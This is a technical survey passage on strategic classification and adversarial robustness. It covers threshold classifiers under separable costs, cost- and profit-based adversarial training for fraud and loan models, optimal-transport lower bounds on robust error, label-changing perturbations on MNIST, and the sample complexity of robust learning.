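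If Δ(x) is the input that a person with original input x ends up submitting, and h(x) is the correct answer for that person, the defender wants to maximise

$$\Pr\big[f(\Delta(x))=h(x)\big].$$

The classifier receives the altered input, but the correct answer depends on the original one. For example, if a classifier predicts how well a child will do at school from the number of books at home, parents can raise the prediction by buying books, but the child won't do better if the books go unread.

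Hardt and colleagues aim for a classifier that stays effective even when everyone knows how it works. They argue that secrecy is fragile, since details leak and outsiders can often work out the rules from the decisions. Regulation also sometimes requires openness.

### Why separable costs lead to a threshold

The best classifier is easy to find if the cost is separable, which means that it has the form

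$$c(x,x')=\max\{0,\;c_2(x')-c_1(x)\}.$$

The function c₁ assigns a value to where a person starts, and c₂ assigns a value to where they end up. In the school example, both values can be the total price of the books in the house, so going from 50 books to 100 costs as much as 50 books.

Suppose the defender accepts some set S of inputs. A person at x can profitably reach S if

$$c_1(x)>\min_{x'\in S}c_2(x')-2.$$

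Only the input in S with the lowest c₂ matters, because everyone who moves can move there. Two classifiers that share this input therefore admit the same people, even if they differ on other inputs. The defender loses nothing by using the simplest such classifier, which accepts x' whenever c₂(x') is at least some threshold t. After people have moved, this rule admits everyone with c₁(x) above t − 2.

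Suppose a place at the school is worth 2.00 and each book costs 0.02, so a place is worth 100 books. If the school wants children from homes with more than 200 books, it should publish a threshold of 300. A family with 201 books will buy 99 more for 1.98. A family with 200 gains nothing by buying the 100 it needs, because they would cost 2.00, as much as the place is worth.

With real data, the defender tries different thresholds and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes after allowing for movement. For m training examples, m + 1 thresholds are enough. The method is fast even when the correct rule h is too complicated to learn efficiently, because people's movement erases the details that are hard to learn. It finds nearly the best classifier for this situation, but even the best may be poor if the number of books people have is a bad guide to whether the school wants them.

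Hardt and colleagues extend the method to people who can choose the lowest of k separable costs. The defender then needs k thresholds and accepts only people who pass all of them. The number of threshold combinations grows quickly, reaching about a billion with 1,000 examples and three costs.

For general costs the problem is much harder, even if the cost is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric and a direct move never costs more than a detour. Finding a classifier very close to the best one is then NP-hard, even for a defender who knows the correct answer for every person. The proof uses a population in which each move costs either 1.5, which is less than the gain from being accepted, or 2.5, which is more. Accepting one input therefore lets in everybody who can reach it at a cost of 1.5, including people who should be rejected. Choosing inputs that admit the right people is as hard as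 solving 3-SAT, because it requires picking one statement from each clause without any contradictions. The theorem doesn't rule out rougher approximations, since the gap it permits shrinks as the population grows.

### Review spam and the cost of a free move

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half were spam. They used 15 features and gave each a cost weight in α:

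$$c(x,x')=\max\{0,\;\alpha\cdot(x'-x)\}.$$

The weights stand for lost revenue rather than money spent. Deleting a web address is easy, but an advertisement without one earns less, so Hardt and colleagues gave the number of addresses a weight of −1, which makes lowering it costly. The number of followers has a weight of 1 because it is costly to raise. The number of words has a weight of 0.1 because a spammer can write as much as they like. The researchers call these values "rather arbitrary".

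To allow for errors in the assumed cost, they had the simulated spammers respond to a different one, which added a squared-distance term and slightly changed the weights in α. They report that the method still beat a standard SVM, even when spammers moved only a little. Mixing the SVM's weights into α often gave a better compromise between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

The added distance term hides a serious problem with the basic cost. The formula adds up all the weighted changes before cutting off the total at zero, so one change can offset another. Deleting web addresses adds 1 to a spammer's cost for each unit removed, but losing followers subtracts 1 per unit. Doing both in equal amounts therefore has a cost of zero, which makes no sense for a real spammer.

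Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, show that every separable cost has a version of this problem. For any two inputs x and z, moving in at least one direction is free. Staying put costs nothing, so c₂(x) ≤ c₁(x) and c₂(z) ≤ c₁(z). Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives

$$\big[c_2(x)-c_1(z)\big]+\big[c_2(z)-c_1(x)\big]\le 0.$$

At least one bracket must be zero or negative, so the move it describes has zero cost. Sundaram and colleagues compare two students, one with 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature, the other with the marks reversed. Each would have to work to look like the other, but a separable cost can't represent effort in both directions. This objection seems decisive for exam marks and for most frauds. It is weaker when everything an applicant can change reduces to one quantity, as in the example of the books.

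### Training on people's responses

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, replace separable costs with general convex ones, such as squared distance. Their method simulates how each person in the training data would respond to the current classifier, then trains on the responses:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(\Delta_\theta(x_i)),y_i\big),\qquad \Delta_\theta(x)=\arg\max_{x'}\;\operatorname{sign}f_\theta(x')-c(x,x').$$

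Adversarial training would instead use the change that most increases the model's loss, but the best change for a deserving applicant may well reduce it.

The response Δ is hard to use with gradient methods because people abruptly stop changing their features when acceptance becomes too costly. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the accept-or-reject decision with a smooth curve, solve a series of easier problems that approximate the person's choice, and compute how the solution shifts when the classifier changes. The classifier has to be linear in the features that people can alter, but it can be a neural network in the others.

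They repeated the spam experiment with the same mixture of linear and squared-distance costs:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, nobody moves | 81% |
| Ordinary training, spammers respond | About 54% |
| Method of Hardt and colleagues, almost no squared-distance cost | About 69% |
| Same method, larger squared-distance share | Falls to 50% |
| Method of Levanon and Rosenfeld, squared-distance share of 0.2 or more | About 80% |

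Guessing would score 50%, so the unprepared classifier was almost useless against responses that cost a spammer less than acceptance was worth. The results also cast doubt on the claim that the threshold method tolerates a wrong cost function. However, the comparison favours the newer method, which was trained on the same cost function that the spammers faced in the test. Its recovery to 80% shows that a defender who knows the costs can prepare for them. The spammers were all simulated, and each responded exactly as the formula prescribes.

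The method also came close to the accuracy achieved without any movement when tested on datasets of credit-card defaults, card fraud and companies in financial distress. These tests used squared-distance costs at three different scales.

### Applicants and hostile attackers

A fraudster wants the bank to make a mistake, but many loan applicants want it to reach the right answer. Sundaram and colleagues describe both with a number r, which measures how much a person prefers the answer +1 to −1. The person chooses x' to maximise

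$$r\cdot\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=+1\}-c(x,x').$$

If r is positive for everyone, everyone wants to be accepted, as in the school example. In a hostile attack, r is always the opposite of the true label, positive for people who deserve rejection and negative for those who deserve acceptance. Preferences can also be mixed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people with paid leave wanted a test under the official criteria, while some people on low incomes without leave wanted to avoid one because they feared losing wages.

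Robust error assumes that whoever changes the data wants the model to be wrong. For a loan model, it counts a creditworthy applicant as an error if some change the applicant could make would get the application rejected, although no applicant would make that change. A defender who uses robust error here gives up accuracy to prevent attacks that would not happen. In fraud detection, the equivalent mistake is to guard against customers who alter their own legitimate payments to get them blocked.

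Helpful movement also takes money or effort. In the school example, suppose one family has 199 books and another has 201, and only the second should get a place. To keep the first family out, the school has to set its threshold at or near 300, so the deserving family must buy about 99 books. Every decision is correct, but that family spends nearly as much as the place is worth to it on books it doesn't read. Levanon and Rosenfeld add a penalty for such spending or effort to the training problem. On credit data, a mild penalty made applicants better off with little or no loss of accuracy, because several models were about equally accurate but required different amounts of effort from applicants.

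Hostility can make the computation easier. Take a linear classifier and a cost given by a norm, and scale the weights so that one unit of cost moves the score by at most one. A person with preference r can then raise the score by r, or lower it by |r| if r is negative. To get every decision right, the defender needs

$$w\cdot x+b\ge -r\ \text{ for people to accept},\qquad w\cdot x+b<-r\ \text{ for people to reject}.$$

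Sundaram and colleagues can find such a classifier efficiently, if one exists, when everyone who deserves rejection wants acceptance at least as much as anyone who deserves acceptance. This condition covers both hostile attackers and applicants who all value acceptance equally. With arbitrary preferences, the standard approach of minimising errors on the training data becomes NP-hard.

### Three datasets and a greedy attack

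Kireev and colleagues made the most direct test of the difference between a fixed budget and a profit margin. Their study covers hostile attackers whose gains vary from input to input, which the original form of strategic classification doesn't allow. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Size | What the attacker can change | Gain | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features |
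|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 3,400 accounts | Activity such as likes and retweets | Number of followers | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| IEEECIS | About 600,000 card payments | Card type, email domain, device type | Payment amount | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit | About 300,000 home-loan applications | 28 of 33 features | Loan amount | 68.0% | 55.6% |

The last column is for a model whose input has zeros in place of every feature the attacker can change. Under the assumed rules, nobody can evade this model by altering an input. It is a demanding baseline because a robust model that is less accurate than it has no advantage over it. On the Twitter data, removing the features barely reduced accuracy, so Kireev and colleagues saw no room for a better defence and tested their training methods only on the payment and loan data.

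Their attack is the greedy search described earlier, which always makes the best change per dollar. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step, rather than one, changed the success rate within a budget by less than a percentage point, and the running time grew in proportion to the number of candidates. The attack also succeeded more often, and at lower cost, than a version of PGD adapted to the same prices.

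Against TabNet, the neural network in the study, the greedy attack cost only 1.03 times the minimum on average. The rare attacks on payments that cost over 100 times the minimum must have changed the card when changing the device or the email domain would have been enough, because the paper's prices are $0.10 for the device, $0.20 for the email domain and $20 for the card.

On the payment data, averaged over three types of model, the attack succeeded 56.6% of the time with a budget of $30 and 56.2% of the time when the budget equalled the payment. Limiting the attacker by a fixed budget or by profit made almost no difference here, since most payments are worth more than it costs to disguise them. On the Twitter data, a $1,000 budget gave an 80.2% success rate, but only 21.6% of attacks both succeeded and broke even. This gap depends on valuing each follower at one dollar, an assumption made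 without evidence in the study.

Against undefended models, the average successful attack on a payment earned between about $10 and $125. TabNet was the most profitable target, and attackers could get nearly every payment in the test data past it. For loans, the average profit was $400,000 to $600,000. These loan figures count the whole loan as gain, which fits an applicant who disappears with the money but not one who repays part of it.

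### Turning prices into a training method

Kireev and colleagues say in their slides that the greedy attack takes one to ten seconds per example. At one second each, attacking 600,000 payments once would take a week, and they train on payments for 400 passes over the data. They therefore replace the exact set of affordable changes with a larger, simpler set that gradient methods can search.

Categories become one-hot features, and the relaxed cost is

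$$\bar c(\bar x,\bar x')=\sum_{i\in C}\frac{m_i}{2}\,\|\bar x_i-\bar x'_i\|_1+\sum_{j\in N}\Big(c_j^{+}[\bar x'_j-\bar x_j]_+ + c_j^{-}[\bar x_j-\bar x'_j]_+\Big).$$

C contains the categorical features, N contains the numeric ones, and mᵢ is the price of the cheapest switch for feature i. Because the relaxed cost is never higher than the real one, the new set includes every change the attacker can afford. It is an l1 ball stretched according to the prices.

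It also includes impossible changes. If a new card costs $20, then $10 buys a card that is half Visa and half MasterCard.

The training attack takes 20 gradient steps. When a step exceeds the budget, the algorithm projects the result back onto the ball. If δᵢ is the change to coordinate i and wᵢ its price per unit, the projection keeps

$$\delta_i^*=\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i|-w_i\lambda,\,0),$$

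where λ is just large enough to bring the total cost down to the budget. Expensive changes shrink fastest, and many disappear.

Some prices are not proportional to distance, but a change of scale can fix this. People can improve a credit score by paying someone with excellent credit to share an account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway to the maximum of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. The total is

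$$c(x,x')=10{,}000\,\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}.$$

If the model reads log₂(1 − x) instead of x, the cost is proportional to distance again.

The only further change needed to train against a profit-seeking attacker is to replace the fixed budget with g(x) − τ for each example, or zero if that is negative. This gives the most protection to the inputs on which an attacker could earn the most. With τ = $200, the $267 payment gets a budget of $67, and the model trains on a $150 payment without any attack.

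### What training achieved

Fixed-budget training worked when the defender assumed the right budget. On both datasets, attackers profited substantially only when they spent more than the defender had assumed in training. A defender who assumed a $10 budget was very vulnerable to an attacker with $1,000.

The payment results cover fewer situations than the list of budgets suggests. Kireev and colleagues trained models against attackers with budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30. At their prices, each of the first three budgets is enough for a new device and email domain but not a new card. These three budgets therefore describe the same real attacker and differ only in how much they let the attacker partly change the card during training, which is impossible in practice. The $30 budget covers all three changes, which together cost $20.30. A model that withstands every combination of the three features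 can hardly use them, and training for $30 reduced accuracy so much that removing the features was the better choice.

Profit-based training also defended against the kind of attacker it assumed. For payments, attackers succeeded only if they would accept a smaller profit than the margin used in training. For loans, however, models trained for margins below $500,000 didn't completely stop attackers who wanted more than the training margin. Training for a margin of $1 million reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

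The more revealing tests gave the defender the wrong kind of attacker:

| Training | Attacker | Card payments | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Wants a profit margin | More robust, but at $30 removing the features is better | Little improvement, and sometimes a higher profit for the attacker |
| Profit margin | Has a fixed budget | More robust than ordinary training | Much more robust, even with a large margin |

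Fixed budgets probably failed on loans because they gave an application for a large loan the same protection as one for a small loan. The largest budget listed for training was $10,000, which buys a single improvement in the credit score. A fraudster who seeks a $500,000 loan and wants a $300,000 profit can spend $200,000, enough for 20 such improvements. The same fraudster could instead change every categorical feature on the price list for about $4,340.

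Training sometimes raised the attacker's measured profit, but this does not necessarily mean the attacker gained more overall, because Kireev and colleagues average profit over successful attacks only. Suppose three attacks earn $10,000, $10,000 and $100,000, an average of $40,000. If training stops the first two, the average rises to $100,000 although the total falls from $120,000 to $100,000. The paper's example of a higher profit is training with a budget of $4,000. Without the total, it is unclear whether that training made things worse or only stopped the less valuable attacks. The small improvement in robustness is firmer evidence against fixed budgets than the rise in profit.

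Kireev and colleagues recommend profit-based training to a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants. At equal accuracy, it consistently did better than fixed-budget training against profit-seeking attackers. Against attackers with a fixed budget, fixed-budget training did better when the budget was small, and profit-based training did better for the largest budgets.

### Invented prices and later tests

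All these results depend on prices that Kireev and colleagues chose. Some are based on darknet markets, while others, such as $1,000 for a fake university diploma, are by the researchers' own account only examples. The researchers also treated the changeable features as independent and avoided those that depend on one another. A real applicant who invents a new job may have to change the stated income and employer to match, so the study may have allowed loan applications that nobody could submit.

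An extra experiment on payments tested the assumption of constant gain. The attacker could alter the amount, and each additional dollar charged also cost the attacker a dollar. Profit-based training still made the model more robust than no defence, but training for a stronger attacker no longer reliably produced a more robust model. Some models trained for large margins withstood the attack better than models trained for small ones. The test was still a mild one, because an attacker who pays a dollar for every extra dollar earns nothing by raising the amount.

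The defences also need a model with gradients, so the study doesn't measure how well they would work on the boosted trees it attacked. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) partly addresses this gap. It trains TabNet against a cost-limited attacker to learn numbers that represent each category, then gives those numbers to other models. The resulting models were more robust than ordinary models and models trained against plain l1 changes. The tests used a cost budget and the same attack as Kireev and colleagues, so they don't show whether profit-based training works better.

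*FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, raises the broader concern that a conclusion about robustness may reflect how researchers ran the evaluation rather than the model. It criticises earlier tabular benchmarks for not focusing on the rarity of fraud, the tree models that companies use, or whether successful attacks are feasible. Rarity matters for the payment results because Kireev and colleagues seem to have tested on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, since their random baseline scores 50%. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent (an invented rate), a model that was right 75% of the time on both kinds would block about 333 legitimate payments for every fraud it caught. A bank would have to set a much stricter threshold for blocking payments, and fraudsters might then need fewer changes to get past it.

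## The best robustness any model can reach under a given constraint

Profit-based training, like the other defences so far, is designed to minimise a model's robust error. The allowed set A(x) partly determines how low that error can go, no matter how the model is trained.

Suppose an attacker can turn a legitimate payment x and a fraudulent payment x' into the same payment z. A classifier must give z a single label, so it will misclassify at least one of the two payments when the attacker changes it to z. More data or a larger network can't prevent this. Two inputs of different classes are in conflict when their allowed sets overlap, meaning that the attacker can turn both into the same input.

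Enlarging the set of changes an attacker may make can never raise the best robustness any model can reach, as Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) prove in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. Extra options for the attacker never lower any classifier's robust error, so they cannot lower the smallest robust error that any classifier achieves.

### Pairing inputs from the two classes

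If one fraud conflicts with a hundred legitimate payments, a classifier can settle all hundred conflicts by accepting an error on that fraud, so the number of conflicts doesn't determine the best achievable robustness. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives the exact limit for two equally likely classes. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one pile of material into the shape of another at the lowest total cost.

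Here each class is a pile with a total weight of 1, spread over its inputs according to how often they occur. A transport plan pairs the weight in one pile with the weight in the other until everything has a partner. Pairing two inputs costs 0 if their allowed sets meet and 1 if they don't. If C is the cost of the cheapest plan, the least robust error that any classifier can reach is

$$R^*=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

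The optimal plan puts a weight of 1 − C on conflicting pairs, the most any plan can. Every classifier fails on at least one member of each such pair. Each class makes up half of all inputs, so every classifier fails on at least (1 − C)/2 of them.

For a finite number of equally likely inputs, some classifier reaches this bound. This follows from König and Egerváry's theorem that the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no members equals the smallest number of inputs whose removal ends every conflict. The classifier may misclassify the removed inputs. The allowed sets of the remaining inputs overlap only within a class, so it can classify every point in them correctly. Bhagoji and colleagues also prove the formula for continuous data under mild conditions. If the defender is limited to one type of model, such as linear classifiers, the formula still gives a lower bound on the error,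 but that type of model may not reach it.

### A worked example

Suppose a model classifies payments using one feature. Two legitimate payments have the values 0 and 3, and two fraudulent ones have the values 5 and 9. All four are equally likely. An attacker can move any value by up to 1 in either direction.

The payments at 3 and 5 can then both become 4, and no other pair conflicts. The plan with the lowest total pairs 3 with 5, which counts as 0, and 0 with 9, which counts as 1. Each pair carries half the weight, so C is 1/2 and the lowest possible robust error is 1/4. A rule that flags every value above 4 achieves this error, because it misses only the fraud at 5, which can be changed to 4.

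| Largest change | Conflicting pairs | Transport cost | Least robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 and 5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2.5 | 3 and 5, 0 and 5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3 and 5, 0 and 5, 3 and 9 | 0 | 1/2 |

Raising the limit from 1 to 2.5 adds a second conflict but doesn't lower the best robustness any model can reach, because both conflicts involve the fraud at 5. When the limit is 3, the best possible model does no better than one that always gives the same answer.

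The table assumes that someone also alters legitimate payments to get them blocked, which customers have no reason to do. If only fraudsters alter their payments, A(x) contains just x for each legitimate payment. Because the legitimate payment stays fixed, a fraud conflicts with it only if the fraudster can turn the fraud into that exact payment. Bhagoji and colleagues use one rule for both classes, but the pairing argument also works with a separate rule for each.

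If the fraudster can make changes of up to 1, the fraud at 5 can get no lower than 4, so it no longer conflicts with the payment at 3. The transport cost is 1 and the lowest possible robust error is 0, which a rule that flags everything above 3.5 achieves. The fraudster needs a change of 2 to create the first conflict and a change of 6 to raise the error to 1/2. Both are twice the distances in the table, so a defender who counts changes that nobody would make can badly underestimate how robust a model could be.

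Pairing also explains an earlier result on card payments, where training against a $30 budget did worse than deleting the features that fraudsters could change. With that budget, a fraudster could turn any fraud into any legitimate payment that matched it on the remaining features. Within each group of matching payments, every fraud conflicts with every legitimate payment, so a classifier does best by labelling the whole group as its more common class. No model can therefore beat the best one that uses only the features the fraudster can't change.

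### Features that an attacker can erase

Bhagoji and colleagues also calculate the ceiling for two classes whose features follow bell curves with averages μ and −μ. If the features are independent with variance 1, each μᵢ is positive and the attacker has an l∞ limit of ε, the least robust error is

$$R^*=Q\Big(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\max(\mu_i-\varepsilon,\,0)^2}\Big),$$

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The attacker moves each feature towards the other class by ε, or by μᵢ if that is smaller. Any feature with μᵢ no larger than ε then has the same distribution in both classes and becomes useless.

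In an invented example, one strong feature has μ = 1.5, a hundred weak ones each have μ = 0.2, and the attacker has ε = 0.2. The best classifier uses all 101 features when there is no attacker, but only the strong feature under attack.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all features | 0.6% | 21.8% |
| Uses the strong feature only | 6.7% | 9.7% |

No classifier can have an error rate below 9.7% under attack, and the one that reaches this rate makes over ten times as many errors on unaltered data as the best classifier for such data. Accuracy under attack conflicts with accuracy on unaltered data because the attacker's limit and the spread of the data have different shapes. When the shapes match, the same classifier is best at every attack budget.

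### Ceilings for real images

To apply the theorem to images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in each of three collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They counted two images from different classes as conflicting if the distance between them was at most twice the attacker's radius, then paired images across the two classes so that as many pairs as possible conflicted.

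With l2 limits, adversarially trained networks fell short of the highest possible robustness, and the gap widened as the radius grew. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10, where training stopped converging at radii above 1.5. With l∞ limits, the highest possible robustness was 100% at almost every radius tested. On CIFAR-10 it fell below 100% only at radii above 0.2, while the defences of 2019 had worked only up to 0.1. On the other two datasets it fell below 100% only at 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

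The true ceilings for all images of the two classes may be lower than these, because the pairing covers only the sampled images and a larger sample would include closer pairs. Still, conflicts between existing images clearly did not limit the robustness of the l∞ defences.

The original theorem covers two classes and a loss that scores each answer as either right or wrong. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to many classes and to other losses, including cross-entropy, which most neural networks are trained to minimise.

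### When the allowed set contains other classes

The ceiling assumes that the original label stays correct throughout A(x), which isn't always true. If a norm ball around a picture of a 3 also contains pictures of a 5, robust error penalises a model for recognising the 5.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for changes to an image that alter its true label while the model's answer stays the same. Most attacks look for changes that alter the model's answer but not the true label. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, and models trained to ignore small changes still answered 3.

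The automated attack searches the training images of other digits for the one closest to a given MNIST digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then moves the original digit towards that image as far as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

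| Limit | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l∞, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l∞, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| l0, typically about 25 pixels | 55% | Not reported |

The MNIST defence that Gilmer and colleagues tested assumes a radius of 0.3, which is already too large for the original label to be reliable.

One defence has a proof that it gives the original label to at least 87% of test digits under any l∞ change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but people no longer see the original digit in many of these images, so keeping the original label is a mistake.

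Robust training made this failure more common. On the automatically generated examples at radius 0.3 that changed people's answers, an undefended network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while the labels of a network trained for that radius never did. Those two figures come from only about 20 images, but models trained across a range of radii showed the same trend. Even models trained for a radius below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an undefended model, so choosing a small radius reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

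A model can learn to ignore changes that matter and still score well on MNIST test data because the digits are centred and tidied, which leaves out ambiguous images between a 3 and a 5. Tidying also creates shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels is a poor guide to whether a real-world digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good clue, even after l∞ changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts by shifting and rotating the digits during training. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

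The transport calculation can't detect any of this. It found no conflicts between the 3s and 7s in MNIST at radius 0.4 because it compares only images in the collection, with their original labels. A ceiling of 100% therefore shows that a model could keep the original labels, even where people would want it to change them.

Finding a better distance measure is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. The measure would have to place every image of a 3 closer to all other 3s than to any image of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that anyone with such a measure could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

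### The standard CIFAR-10 benchmark

MNIST defences use unusually large radii. The standard test for photographs is CIFAR-10 with an l∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a record 73.71% robust accuracy on this test, about three points above the earlier best. The model's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%, while the best ordinary models reach nearly 100%.

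To estimate how far the approach could go, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million adjustable numbers on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

N is the size of the model, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. In the full formula, B and E also depend on image quality. However large N and D become, the loss never falls below E. With perfect artificial images, that minimum loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this accuracy would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

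The attack fooled the researchers' best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. The people got about 64% right, 25% below their score on the unaltered versions. The researchers classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because too few raters could identify the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, for instance because a horse now looked like a different animal.

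Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

The invalid images are good evidence that part of the apparent gap comes from the benchmark. The 90% figure is less certain, because all three people belonged to the research team and misread some images even before the attack. The formula also extrapolates from models that score below 75% to a limit at 90%, so its agreement with the human average could be partly luck. Most of the gap is real, because 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled the model were still recognisable.

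This limit is compatible with the earlier calculation, which put the ceiling for two CIFAR-10 classes at 100% for radii well beyond 8/255, because the two limits concern different questions. No two photographs in that sample can become the same image at a radius of 8/255, so a model could in principle give every altered image its original label. But that model would have to keep calling an image a horse after people had stopped seeing one, so a score above the human level would be a sign of excessive invariance.

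### Learning a model close to the ceiling

Even when a good robust classifier exists, the defender has to find it from a limited number of examples. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of inputs, k, that the family can label in every possible way. If k is finite, enough examples guarantee a classifier close to the best in the family. The number needed grows in proportion to k, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023).

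Cullina and colleagues adapt this measure to an attacker. For each classifier, they record whether it gives one answer throughout A(x) or a mixture of answers. A mixture counts as wrong whatever the true label, because the attacker can always pick the wrong answer. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which the family can produce every pattern of successes and failures. If it is k, then choosing the classifier with the lowest robust error on m examples gets within γ of the family's best robust error, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

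$$m\ge K\,\frac{k\log(k/\gamma)+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

for some fixed constant K.

For linear classifiers with n features, the ordinary VC dimension is n + 1, and the adversarial VC dimension is also n + 1 when the attacker's changes are limited to any norm ball. For other families, the adversarial VC dimension can be far larger or far smaller than the ordinary one. It is at most 1 if the attacker can turn any input into any other, because every classifier that gives more than one answer then fails on every input. The best classifier is easy to learn in that case, but it is useless.

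The result for linear classifiers covers the hardest possible data. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that for some easy data made up of two bell-shaped clusters, the number of examples needed for ordinary learning doesn't grow with the number of features, while robust learning needs at least about the square root of the number of features. An attacker can therefore make learning require many more examples even when the worst-case guarantee stays the same.

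*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that any family with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the allowed sets, provided the learner knows them. But the learner may have to output a classifier outside the family, and the number of examples the paper's method needs can be exponential in the VC dimension.

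The counterexample has a VC dimension of at most 1. It uses many inputs, all with the true label +1 and with allowed sets that don't overlap. Each classifier in the family outputs +1 everywhere except at a few hidden points inside some of the allowed sets, where it outputs −1. No two classifiers share a hidden point. From the training examples, a learner can tell which classifiers have no hidden points in the allowed sets of the inputs seen so far, but it learns nothing about the other inputs. A learner that has to pick one classifier from the family can therefore choose badly even if a perfect one exists. A majority vote of any three classifiers is always right, because at most one of them outputs −1 at any point.

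Adversarial training picks one network from a fixed family, so in principle it can have this problem. But the construction is artificial and doesn't show that real networks have it.

Sundaram and colleagues define a similar measure, the strategic VC dimension, for people who respond to a classifier out of self-interest. Under the separable costs of Hardt and colleagues, it is at most 2 for every family of classifiers if nobody is indifferent between the two answers, and at most 1 if everyone wants to be accepted. With a dimension this low, few examples are enough to learn a classifier. This fits the earlier result that no rule does better than a simple threshold when everyone wants to be accepted.

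For linear classifiers on n features, the strategic VC dimension is n + 1 if the same norm measures how hard it is for each person to change their features, even if people value acceptance differently. If the norm differs from person to person, the dimension can be infinite with only two features. Sundaram and colleagues prove this by placing any number of people at almost the same point and giving each a differently shaped region that they can reach. For any choice of whom to accept, some straight line lets exactly those people reach the accepted side.

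The same construction makes the adversarial VC dimension infinite when each input has its own allowed set. This removes the guarantee for choosing the linear classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training data. Against hostile attackers, the theorem of Montasser and colleagues still applies, because the ordinary VC dimension of linear classifiers with two features is 3. Some algorithm can therefore learn a classifier that matches the best linear one, but that classifier may not be linear.

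## What happens when the assumed constraint is wrong

The guarantees discussed so far cover only the changes that the defender assumed an attacker could make. If the assumed limit is too low, attackers can make changes that weren't covered in training. If it is too high, training the model to resist changes that no attacker can make reduces its accuracy. The assumed set of changes can also have the wrong shape, including some that attackers can't make and leaving out some that they can. Sometimes the defender doesn't know the limit, or the limit changes after training.

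### Budgets that are too low or too high

A model trained to resist attacks within one budget has no guarantee against an attacker with a larger one. Robust error never falls as the budget grows. When attackers buy whole items, such as a $20 card, the error rises in jumps.

Assuming too high a budget can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In the earlier example of four payments, a defender who prepares for moves of 3 has no reason to prefer the best rule for moves of 1 over a rule that always gives the same answer. Yet without an attack, the constant rule is wrong about half of all payments, while the best rule for moves of 1 makes no mistakes.

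Learning from live decisions also gets harder as the number of possible moves grows. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) study a defender who judges applicants one at a time and sees only their altered features. A graph lists the moves open to each applicant, and Δ is the largest number of moves open to anyone. Every deterministic method can make at least Δ − 1 mistakes, even when some classifier would make none. Their method makes at most a constant times Δ ln|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of candidate classifiers. The factor Δ disappears when applicants are not strategic. They extend the method to a defender whose graph includes all the real moves but also some false ones.

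### When low price estimates are enough

The argument of Kireev and colleagues that a lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough can be stated exactly. Let ĉ be the estimated cost and c the true one, with ĉ(x, x') ≤ c(x, x') for every possible change. Then

$$c(x,x')\le B\;\Rightarrow\;\hat c(x,x')\le B.$$

If the assumed set includes every change the real attacker can make, the model's robust error against that attacker is no higher than the defender calculated.

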